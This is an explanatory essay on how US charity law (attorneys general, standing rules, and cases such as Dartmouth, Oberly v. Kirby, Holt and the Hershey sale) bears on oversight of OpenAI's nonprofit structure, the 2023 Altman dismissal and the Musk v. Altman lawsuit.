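# State intervention in contested charities as a precedent for overseeing mission-driven AI labs

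## Charities, their boards and the state officials who supervise them

In the United States, a charity must by law use its assets for a stated public purpose and not for private owners. Its board decides how to pursue that purpose, and sometimes makes decisions that donors, staff or neighbours regard as a betrayal of it, such as selling a hospital, moving a museum to another city or dismissing a popular chief executive. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can challenge the board in court, and it is mostly this official and the judge hearing the case who determine whether the decision stands. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015, and a charity still appoints the board of its business. The law that developed around colleges, orphanages and hospitals therefore applies to one of the largest AI labs, and the older disputes are the closest thing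 to a track record for outside intervention in its affairs.

### Trusts and nonprofit corporations

American charities take two main legal forms. The older is the charitable trust, in which trustees hold property for a charitable purpose under the founder's terms, which they cannot rewrite unless the founder gave them that power. Most charities today are nonprofit corporations, which own their property outright and act through directors. A nonprofit corporation may pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it may not issue stock, pay dividends or distribute profits to the people who control it. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter for the National Association of Attorneys General, calls these limits the "nondistribution constraint".

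The difference between the forms is clearest when a charity wants to change direction. Directors of a nonprofit corporation can usually amend its purposes by a vote, but it is less clear how they may then use the money it already holds. In *Whose Public?*, a study of how states police charities, the law professor Evelyn Brody (2004) found that some courts treat gifts made before the vote as still tied to the old purpose. The law is firmer when a donor attached an explicit condition. New York's highest court held in 1939 that a charitable corporation may not take a gift for one purpose and spend it on another without a court's permission.

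Trustees and directors both owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage property for a benefit other than their own. The duty of care requires them to make proper inquiries before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. Carlson and Calder add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to follow the law and keep to the organisation's mission and governing documents. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a separate duty, and Brody doubts that it should be pressed too far, since a college with ever fewer applicants may serve nobody by staying open because its alumni want it to. Trust law traditionally held trustees to a stricter standard of care than corporate law applied to directors. Some legislatures have removed the distinction by declaring charity directors to be trustees, while the model statute for nonprofit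 corporations expressly provides that they are not. In 2021 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tried to settle such questions with a Restatement, a summary of the law that courts find persuasive but need not follow. The institute set out the same rules for all charities, whatever their legal form, as far as it could.

The directors of a business owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, who can vote directors out, sue them or sell their shares. A charity has no shareholders with a claim on its profits. Under the Restatement, which the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes, a charity's fiduciaries owe their duties "to the charity's purposes rather than to a specific person or persons". Carlson and Calder's example of a trustee who takes money from a scholarship fund for poor children shows the practical problem. The children who would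 have won the scholarships do not know who they are, and nobody has lost money that was already theirs, so nobody has the ordinary reason or right to sue.

### The attorney general and the court

English law filled this gap with a public official. Courts of chancery began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the Crown claimed a role as *parens patriae*, the parent of the country, with a duty to defend subjects who could not defend themselves. The king's senior lawyer, the attorney general, exercised that role for charities. According to the ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's website, a trust was generally valid only if someone could enforce it against the trustees. A trust for the public at large had no such person until the attorney general stood in for the public.

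After the Revolution, American courts at first refused to recognise the English power to enforce charitable trusts. The Supreme Court changed course in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844), holding that courts could enforce these trusts under the common law even if no statute said so, and in most states the attorney general took over enforcement. The common law gave attorneys general no routine way to find out what charities were doing, so states began to require registration and reports, starting with New Hampshire in 1943. In most states the attorney general is still the only person who can sue over the misuse of charitable funds, although courts have allowed a few others to do so.

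An attorney general can investigate, inspect a charity's books, summon witnesses and negotiate, but only a court can give the board an order. A judge can issue an injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act, often early in a case to keep things as they are. A judge can also cancel a transfer of property, demand a full accounting, replace a trustee, put a receiver in charge, make directors repay improper benefits or dissolve the corporation.

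Cy pres (from a Law French phrase meaning "as near as possible") is a judicial power found almost entirely in charity law. It lets a court change a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impracticable to carry out or, in some states, wasteful, but the court must choose a new purpose close to the old one. A board does not meet the test merely by thinking of a better use for the money. Brody describes a fund for the U.S. Coast Guard Academy that was to pay out its income as an annual prize for the best physics and chemistry student in the graduating class. The prize would have been so big that the academy threatened to turn the gift down unless it could spend most of the money on science fellowships and visiting posts. A federal court agreed in 1993, removing the oversized prize but keeping science education as the purpose.

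Few disputes reach a judgment. A charity under investigation risks losing donations, contracts and staff while the case continues, and Brody reports that it usually prefers to settle quietly. This preference gives attorneys general more influence than their formal powers suggest, and it leaves few written decisions that show the limits of those powers.

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, and an elected official has reasons to pursue cases that are popular with voters and avoid those that would offend powerful people. The office is also short of staff. Michigan's auditors reported in 2002 that California had ten lawyers for its charities, or one for every 8,200 registered organisations. New York's charities bureau was tracking 40,000 charities with six accountants and a file of index cards when it missed the looting of Hale House, a children's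 shelter in New York City. More money would not solve every problem, however. When Pennsylvania's legislature investigated the collapse of New Era, a fraudulent foundation, in 1995, its investigators blamed the regulators' deference to a well-connected founder rather than a lack of staff.

### What the state may not do

A charity serves the public, but the state does not own it. The leading authority for this is the Dartmouth College case, which arose from a quarrel over the college's president. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* (O'Kelley, 2021), King George III chartered the college in 1769 under twelve trustees with the right to choose their own successors. In 1815 the trustees removed the president, John Wheelock, the founder's son. Wheelock fought back, and in 1816 the New Hampshire legislature amended the charter and authorised a new board, which reinstated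 him. The old trustees refused to recognise the new board. For a time there were two Dartmouths, each with its own students and faculty, and the old trustees sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the college's trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). It held that the college's charter was a contract and that New Hampshire had violated the clause of the Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that donors had promised contributions if the Crown would create the college, and that once it did, they handed over their property in reliance on the charter. The court also rejected the idea that a charitable or educational purpose turns a private corporation into a public one under the legislature's control.

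States soon got around part of this by reserving the power, in their corporation statutes, to amend charters later. New York's highest court ruled in 1909 that such a power covers any term not fundamental to the corporation's object and property. But the core of the decision survives. Massachusetts judges advised in 1921 that a legislature may not end a charitable trust or change its administration on the ground that doing so would be expedient. None of this protects a board from a suit to enforce its existing charter. To override a board, an attorney general must argue from the charity's purpose and the directors' duties, and it is not enough that the state would have chosen differently.

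Judges also limit intervention by deferring to directors' honest decisions. Under the business judgment rule, directors must act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe that they are serving the charity, but they do not have to be right. The Kansas Supreme Court said in 1998 that courts should stay out of a corporation's internal affairs absent "the greatest emergency". An earlier Kansas decision had listed what would justify stepping in: bad faith, neglect of duty, fraud, wilful abuse of discretion, breach of trust, or perversion of the corporation's purpose. A California appeals court held in 1970 that the attorney general is not a "super administrator" with a say in a charity's contracts.

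Brody defends this restraint by arguing that neither prosecutors nor judges know how to run a hospital or a museum, and that a state official who tries will tend to favour local jobs and voters over the charity's purpose. She advises enforcers to police the fiduciaries' conduct and leave the ends to the board. The rule is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. In 2001 the Art Institute of Chicago, which had put nearly $400 million of its $667 million endowment into hedge funds, learned that it had lost almost all of a $23 million investment. "This is the risk of the game," said one trustee. "And we lost. And so what?" If the board had studied the fund and been unlucky, the trustee was right in law. If it had bought something it did not understand, it may have breached its duty of care. An outsider can tell which happened only by looking closely at how the board reached its decision.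 The rule is even harder to apply to changes of purpose, because the end itself is in dispute. Brody leaves open whether courts should treat such changes as a special case.

### How OpenAI came under charity law

OpenAI's founders chose the corporate form. On 8 December 2015 they filed a certificate in Delaware, reproduced in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), that created a nonprofit corporation to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. The corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person", has no stock, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for public use. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges from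 backers who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation provides for no members, while its bylaws make the serving directors the only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. Under either document, the board answered to itself and ultimately to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it worked. California requires charities that do business or hold charitable assets in the state to register with its attorney general. On its registration form, OpenAI gave an address in Mountain View and reported that it had received its first assets in January 2016. The attorney general's office stamped the form in August 2017, well past the thirty days that California allows.

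OpenAI's purpose later became more ambitious. Its amended articles commit it "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which critics of the company appeal to the two attorneys general, quotes this wording. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work.

Donations did not cover the cost of OpenAI's attempt to build artificial general intelligence. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and only directors without a stake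 could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft became the main outside investor and eventually put in $13 billion. Investors in another subsidiary signed an agreement advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Federal tax law explains some of this design. In a 2024 essay, the nonprofit law scholar Benjamin Leff traced it to a test that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted after a wave of hospital mergers in the 1990s. If a charity goes into business with investors and keeps control, the IRS presumes that the business serves the charity's purpose. The test relies on directors with no money at stake to choose the mission over profit when the two conflict.

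On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid" with it, which hindered its ability to do its job. The four remaining directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independents, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. By 21 November the board had agreed to take him back. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on the new board.

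The OpenAI episode resembles Dartmouth's. A state legislature installed a new board at Dartmouth to restore the college's president, and the Supreme Court undid the change under the Constitution's contract clause. The pressure at OpenAI came from employees and an investor, so the clause, which restrains only states, did not apply.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. In court, those criticisms would bear on the directors' duty of care. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by three specialists in nonprofit law (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), argues that a board that could no longer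 supervise its chief executive, and so could not tell whether he was advancing the charity's purpose, acted responsibly if it dismissed him for that reason. It also notes that the employees who protested had a financial interest in a company then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

Leff saw evidence on both sides. The directors' ability to dismiss Altman over Microsoft's objection showed that they had legal control, but their reversal within days raised the question of who held power in practice. Charity law is poorly equipped to answer that question because courts defer to directors' honest decisions, whether to dismiss a chief executive or to rehire him. A court would have needed proof of bad faith, neglect or self-interest to overturn either decision.

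A later board could not simply give the charity's assets away. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz note that Delaware's courts regard a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes. Those assets may include intellectual property as well as cash, since OpenAI said in an early filing obtained by the Associated Press that it meant to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed.

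By late 2024 Altman was exploring a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control. After negotiations with both attorneys general, a different plan took effect in October 2025. It kept the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the Delaware statute, which requires these directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. A charity has no stockholders whose interests its directors must weigh. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it.

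## Who can take a charity's board to court

When an attorney general declines to act against a charity's board, the dispute usually ends there, because few other people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A charity's beneficiaries can seldom sue for themselves, so legislatures and judges have had to choose others to sue for them. They have chosen few, because defending lawsuits uses money the charity could otherwise spend on its purpose.

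FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code § 5142* lists who may sue in California over a breach of charitable trust. It allows suits by the charity itself, a member suing in its name, an officer, a director, or someone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. (A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the charity stops using it as agreed.) The attorney general may also sue, or give a private person, called a relator, permission to do so. Any other plaintiff must notify the attorney general, who can join the case.

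Section 5142 also limits what any of these plaintiffs can win. A court may not cancel or halt a contract unless all the parties to it are in the lawsuit and the order would be equitable. It also may not do so if a party has already paid money in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction. If a plaintiff waits until a charity has taken in outside investors, the court may therefore be unable to cancel the deal.

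### The attorney general

In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal said the attorney general has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts. But the right to sue doesn't guarantee a win, and the clearest example is from Delaware, whose law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors.

The Delaware case began as a family quarrel. Fred M. Kirby founded the F.M. Kirby Foundation as a charitable corporation in 1931. By 1973 his grandson Fred was its only member, and so the only person who could choose its directors, although its certificate required at least three members. According to Justice Walsh's opinion in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the younger Fred left the vacancies open for eleven years, then secretly made his wife and four children members. His three siblings, who sat on the board with him, found out in 1986 and tried to oust the new members by amending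 the bylaws. He removed the siblings from the board, and they sued.

Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined the case on the public's behalf. He agreed with the siblings that Fred had entrenched himself, but he also challenged a deal that all four of them had approved. The foundation held 15% of Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, and federal tax law required it to cut that stake to 2% by 1986. In 1985 the foundation traded 1.1 million Alleghany shares to the company for 2.1 million American Express shares, at market prices. Every foundation director personally owned a large block of Alleghany stock. Oberly argued that the foundation should have received part of the $26 million that Alleghany saved in tax, and that the directors should have looked for other buyers and asked an investment bank whether the terms were fair. He wanted the court to appoint enough independent directors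 to end the family's control.

The outcome depended on whether trust law or corporate law applied. Oberly asked the court to apply trust law, which forbids almost all self-dealing by a trustee. The Delaware Supreme Court chose corporate law, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation has chosen corporate law's more flexible rules. Under those rules, a deal in which directors have a personal interest can stand if independent directors approve it, or if the interested directors prove its "entire fairness" in court. Fairness covers both the price and how the parties reached it. None of the Kirby directors was independent, so they had to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

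The defendants met their burden of proof without calling a witness, because the judges found the proof in Oberly's evidence. It showed that the foundation had to sell, that any other buyer would probably have demanded a discount, and that the foundation's lawyer had bargained for more than a month. Oberly lost on every claim. The court agreed that Fred had broken the foundation's certificate by leaving the seats empty for so long, but he had since filled them, so the court had nothing left to order.

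Oberly still left attorneys general grounds to challenge a charity's board. Walsh wrote that the people who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If independent directors approved a deal that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets, their approval would not bind the charity. The attorney general would carry the burden of proof, and the court did not say how closely it would examine the deal. It added that Delaware's courts have a duty to remove a faithless charity director, whereas in a business they would generally leave that choice to the stockholders. An attorney general who objected to a transaction approved by OpenAI's independent directors would therefore start at a disadvantage, but could argue that the transaction threatened the charity's mission, which a stockholder of an ordinary company could not do.

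Oberly himself complained that the public should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law gives the attorney general the job, and that by not challenging a deal the attorney general "would effectively ratify it". That is a serious consequence for staying silent, since some of these offices know little about the charities they supervise. The rule remains in use. In April 2026 a Delaware judge cited *Oberly* in a dispute over a small foundation, where the attorney general had objected to the backdating of a director's election (Delaware Courts, 2026).

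### Directors who lose the vote

Directors know more than the attorney general about what a charity is doing, and a California court decided in 1964 that a minority of a charity's directors may sue. Since 1914, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons in Los Angeles had trained osteopaths, who emphasized the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of its trustees resolved to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees asked a court to stop them. The attorney general, Stanley Mosk, had reviewed the plan and found that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He refused to let the three sue in his name as "relators" and argued that they could not sue at all without his consent.

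The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*. Justice Traynor (1964) wrote that the statutes required the attorney general to act against breaches of trust but did not bar others from doing so. An attorney general may never hear of a breach, or may have time to pursue only the most serious ones. Traynor saw little risk of harassing lawsuits, because trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity's affairs. The attorney general would also have to be a party to the suit and could represent the public in it.

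Traynor also held that Mosk had applied the wrong test. Donors had given money for osteopathy, and the trustees could not spend it on something else merely because that would also benefit the public. By the same reasoning, an official who approves any charity's change of direction because it seems good for the state or its economy has not established that the change is lawful.

Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the legislature had given the power to the attorney general alone and could have shared it if it wished. The majority decided only that the three could sue and that their complaint, if true, described a breach. It left for trial the question of whether the college's teaching would change.

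A minority director who sues can expect to lose the next board election, as Debra Turner did. Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego and the partner of its late founder. She alone opposed a settlement with his disinherited son that cost $15 million including tax, and in May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors. That November they nominated and re-elected one another, and nobody nominated her. Two lower courts then threw out her case because she was no longer a director. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) reversed them. The charity statutes require only that a director hold office when the case begins, whereas a shareholder who sells out generally loses the right to continue a suit on the company's behalf. She wrote that any other rule would let accused directors end a lawsuit by removing the plaintiff from the board.

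The *Turner* decision came three months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. A federal judge later took the view that section 5142 covers OpenAI. On that view, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley could have sued while still on the board if they believed their colleagues were about to breach the charity's trust, and they could have continued the case after leaving. Because they left without suing, they could no longer sue as directors.

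### Donors

American law long gave donors no say over a gift once they had made it. The second Restatement of Trusts, published in 1959, expressly barred the person who creates a charitable trust, called the settlor, from suing to enforce it. Delaware's Court of Chancery faced such a claim in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), after the death of the billionaire Howard Hughes. The attorney general and an administrator of Hughes's estate sued together to determine who should control the institute. The institute moved to have the estate dismissed from the case, and Chancellor Marvel granted the motion.

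Opinion has since moved towards letting donors sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. The foundation said the university had not filled the post as promised. The third Restatement, in 2012, listed settlors among the people who may enforce a charitable trust. This was meant to honour donors' reasonable expectations and provide more enforcement than attorneys general could supply.

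Even under the newer rule, most donors have no separate trust to enforce, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. A gift to a hospital for medical research does, so a donor who wants to sue years later needs evidence of what the gift was for, preferably in writing.

### People with a special interest, and relators

Courts sometimes let other people sue if their stake in a charity goes beyond the public's. In a 2022 case over the rights to Narcotics Anonymous's publications, a California court limited this exception to irrevocable charitable trusts, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. It is harder to say how closely a person must be connected to the charity to qualify.

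A Pennsylvania court answered this question in *In re Milton Hershey School* (opinion by Justice Eakin, 2006), a case about a school for orphans that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife endowed in 1909. According to the opinion, the school's alumni association, formed in 1930 at Hershey's direction, came to believe around 1990 that the trust was diverting money from the children. The association complained to the attorney general and helped pay for an investigation, which found that the trustees were departing from the trust's intent. The attorney general obtained an agreement on reforms in 2002, the year the trust also tried to sell the chocolate company. In 2003 the parties replaced that agreement with one that largely undid the reforms, and the association sued to restore the original.

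An intermediate court voted four to three to allow the suit. It considered how extraordinary the challenged acts were, whether there had been misconduct, how effective the attorney general had been, how the plaintiffs were related to the charity, and the particular circumstances. The alumni did well on every factor. The trust had more than $5 billion and was serving fewer children, and the alumni had uncovered the problem.

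The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed in December 2006. Eakin wrote that the association "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the outcome, and that its concern, however strong, did not amount to an actual interest. The court had earlier let a Catholic diocese sue a foundation because the founder had given the diocese's bishop a role in choosing scholarship winners. But Hershey's deed gave the alumni no role and said that pupils stopped benefiting when they graduated. The founder had not wanted a "shadow board" of graduates. The alumni could urge the attorney general to act, and any dispute they had over the 2003 agreement was with that office.

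This keeps thousands of former pupils from litigating every decision a school makes, but it leaves the best-informed critics able only to appeal to the official whose decision they are criticising. OpenAI's critics would face an even greater obstacle because its purpose is to benefit "all of humanity", so a user, an employee or a safety researcher would struggle to name an interest that sets them apart from everyone else. It makes sense that the Not For Private Gain group addressed an open letter to two attorneys general.

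Relator status offers outsiders a way round this. The attorney general decides whether the claim deserves a hearing, and the relator does the work, which suits an office with few lawyers. But it does not help people who think the attorney general decided wrongly, as the three trustees in *Holt* found when Mosk turned them down.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the largest test of a private plaintiff's power over an AI lab. Musk, OpenAI's co-founder and early co-chair, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court, and Microsoft also became a defendant. His central claim was that his gifts formed a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that the defendants had broken both conditions. He also alleged fraud and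 unjust enrichment.

OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. The judge refused on 15 January 2026. In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) followed the third Restatement and held that Musk could sue as the settlor. She also held that he had a special interest, because he had kept a right to advise on the money and had some evidence that it came with conditions. OpenAI objected that most of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own what donors put in. She replied that excluding such donors would leave a great many charitable trusts unenforced.

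She also rejected the argument that section 5142 does not apply to a corporation formed in Delaware. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, worked, and allegedly broken its duties in California. The ruling gives OpenAI's directors, officers, and donors a basis for suing under California law, although other judges need not follow a trial court's decision.

A trial had to settle whether Musk had attached any conditions to his donations. In September 2017 he had written that OpenAI's leaders should "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or do something on their own, and that he would stop funding them until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" is a loose name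 for a public benefit corporation.) OpenAI argued that Musk had simply given to its general mission, in which case there was no trust to break.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for fraud, so that claim was barred if he discovered the alleged wrong, or should have, before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in 2019, and in 2020 Musk commented publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that the change was gradual and that he grasped its extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion. He also said nobody had told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence was close enough to need a trial.

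Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the amount at $150 billion. Shortly before the trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, the judge postponed all questions of remedy until liability was decided. She also made the jury advisory, so it would give her its findings and she would make the decision.

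The case never reached the remedies phase. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed on the same ground.

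The jurors decided only what Musk knew and by what date, so no court has decided whether his gifts carried conditions or whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose by building a business. Both sides spoke as though a court had. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told the Daily Journal that the jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", while Musk insisted that the only open question was when the defendants had stolen a charity.

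Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. There was no news coverage of a filed appeal or a ruling up to early December 2026, though a filing could easily have gone unreported. His antitrust and unfair-competition claims, which Gonzalez Rogers had assigned to a separate phase, did not depend on charity law.

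A private plaintiff's case depends on that person's own history with the charity. Traynor favoured insiders in *Holt* because they learn of breaches early, but that knowledge also starts the limitation period, so an insider who waits to see how a change turns out may lose the claim. OpenAI changed over several years, from setting up a subsidiary with capped profits to making much larger deals with Microsoft, which makes it hard to tell when to sue. The verdict did not decide whether a plaintiff with a different history would also have been too late.

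Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Savitt calling the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival can be right about the law, but removing OpenAI's chief executive from its board and undoing its corporate structure would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the public. A judge would have had to separate the public's interest from xAI's. Attorneys general have political motives, but they do not sell a competing product.

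The lawsuit did make public much that a quiet settlement would probably have kept private. Besides Brockman's notes, it revealed that investors in the 2019 subsidiary could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remaining profits, and the trial exposed conflicts of interest among OpenAI's leaders. Few other donors could have taken a case that far. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars, had emails that arguably recorded his terms, and could pay for 21 months of litigation against two of the richest companies in the industry.

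## Blocking the sale of a company that a charity controls

In 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School tried to sell the chocolate company that funded the school. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop them, and they abandoned the sale. The founder's deed let the trustees sell, and they had a conventional reason to, but the sale threatened people outside the charity. The case is useful for judging how far a state may go against a board that appeared to be acting within its powers. It also resembles OpenAI's position, since a charity with a minority of the shares controlled a very large business.

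### The attempted sale

In 1918 Milton Hershey gave his stock in the company to the school's trust. By 2002 the trust owned 32% of Hershey Foods but held 77% of the votes, because some of its shares carried extra voting rights. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) calculate in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that the stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets. The 17 directors of the Hershey Trust Company, which managed those assets, also ran the school.

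The trustees said they wanted to diversify. Spreading money equally across ten unrelated companies with the same prospects gives the same expected return as owning one, with a tenth of the variance (a measure of how widely returns swing). A charity with over half its money in one company therefore takes on extra risk without raising its expected return. The collapse of Enron had made the trustees more aware of this, and so had Fisher's own office. A deputy attorney general met the board in December 2001 and implied that it should diversify, according to *Milton Hershey's Trust*, the lawyer E. Daniel Larkin's review of a Hershey biography for Philanthropy Roundtable. The office had not recommended selling the whole company.

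The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on 25 July 2002. Hershey had built the town around his factory, which many residents expected a buyer to close. The company's chief executive, Richard Lenny, tearfully told employees about the plan and said publicly that he disagreed with the trust. Residents held a "Derail the Sale" rally, and six former trustees spoke against the plan. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that autumn, and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, both opposed the sale.

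Fisher met several trustees on 6 August and urged them to diversify in some other way. They considered his proposals for a day and decided to go ahead with the sale process. On 12 August he asked the county's Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to make the trustees show why a sale should not need the court's approval. Eleven days later he asked for an injunction to stop them from committing to a buyer in the meantime. His main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey Foods. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the old one in Hershey.

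Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction, a clear example of an early holding order, on 4 September, the day after the hearing. His opinion, reproduced in the appeal ruling *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), left bidders free to prepare offers but barred the trustees from any agreement or understanding that could commit them to a sale. He reasoned that nobody could undo a completed sale, whereas a short delay was unlikely to drive bidders away. He could grant the injunction without deciding whether the sale was lawful, because Fisher had raised "substantial legal questions" and a sale would end the case before anyone answered them.

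By the deadline of 14 September, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the Hershey factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered $10.5 billion. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On 17 September the trustees met for ten hours, and just before midnight they announced they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

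The next day the Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction by four votes to one and told Morgan to rule on the merits within 30 days, but the trustees had already abandoned the sale. Lawyers quoted in the press had expected the appeal to succeed, so the trustees might have won if they had kept fighting. The injunction was meant to stop the sale until a judge could rule on the dispute, but it also gave opponents two more weeks to pressure the trustees, and no court ever decided whether they could sell.

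Morgan lifted the injunction on 16 October. He ordered the trustees to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any future plan to sell control, and California later obtained a similar term from OpenAI. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust* reports that he also called for a "reconstituting" of the trust. In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale. Their four replacements all came from central Pennsylvania. Fisher had lost the election a week before the announcement, after running advertisements that said he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs.

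### Whether the trustees owed the town anything

Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust's investments were imprudently concentrated and that diversifying them was desirable, but they saw no need to do so within weeks. They mainly argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public.

The trustees answered that a charity benefits the public by achieving its purpose, which here was to house and educate poor children. Jobs at a company in its portfolio were not part of that purpose. The deed required the trust's income to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. It gave the trustees full power over investments and did not require them to keep the company.

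Morgan thought the attorney general could ask whether a trustee's act harmed the public interest, "even if authorized under the trust instrument". He accepted that trustees must serve their beneficiaries and not third parties, but he knew of no case that had applied this rule against an attorney general trying to prevent harm to the public.

Morgan also doubted that the sale was sensible for the school. In 1999 the trust's officers had asked him to let them spend surplus income on a research institute, and had sworn that the school had more than enough money to run forever. He had refused. Now they wanted to sell every share, and had not explained why they could not sell some and keep control. State law did not require them to diversify, because the general duty to diversify that Pennsylvania adopted in 1999 exempted existing trusts. Morgan concluded that the plan might be unreasonable enough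 to be an abuse of discretion.

Abuse of discretion is an old ground for overriding trustees, and an attorney general can argue it without claiming to represent the town. The argument from public harm could justify intervention in far more cases, because most large charities employ people, own land or hold shares, and almost any big decision about these hurts somebody.

Judge Pellegrini made this objection in his dissent from the Commonwealth Court's ruling. He reviewed the three precedents Morgan had relied on and found that none allowed an attorney general to pursue a goal outside the trust. In one, heirs had tried to end a trust for orphans without making the attorney general a party, and the attorney general's role was to protect the children the founder had meant to help. Pellegrini concluded that the attorney general can intervene only if trustees break the terms of the trust or the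 terms themselves are against the public interest. In his view, a broader power could make the office "co-trustee" of every charity in the state.

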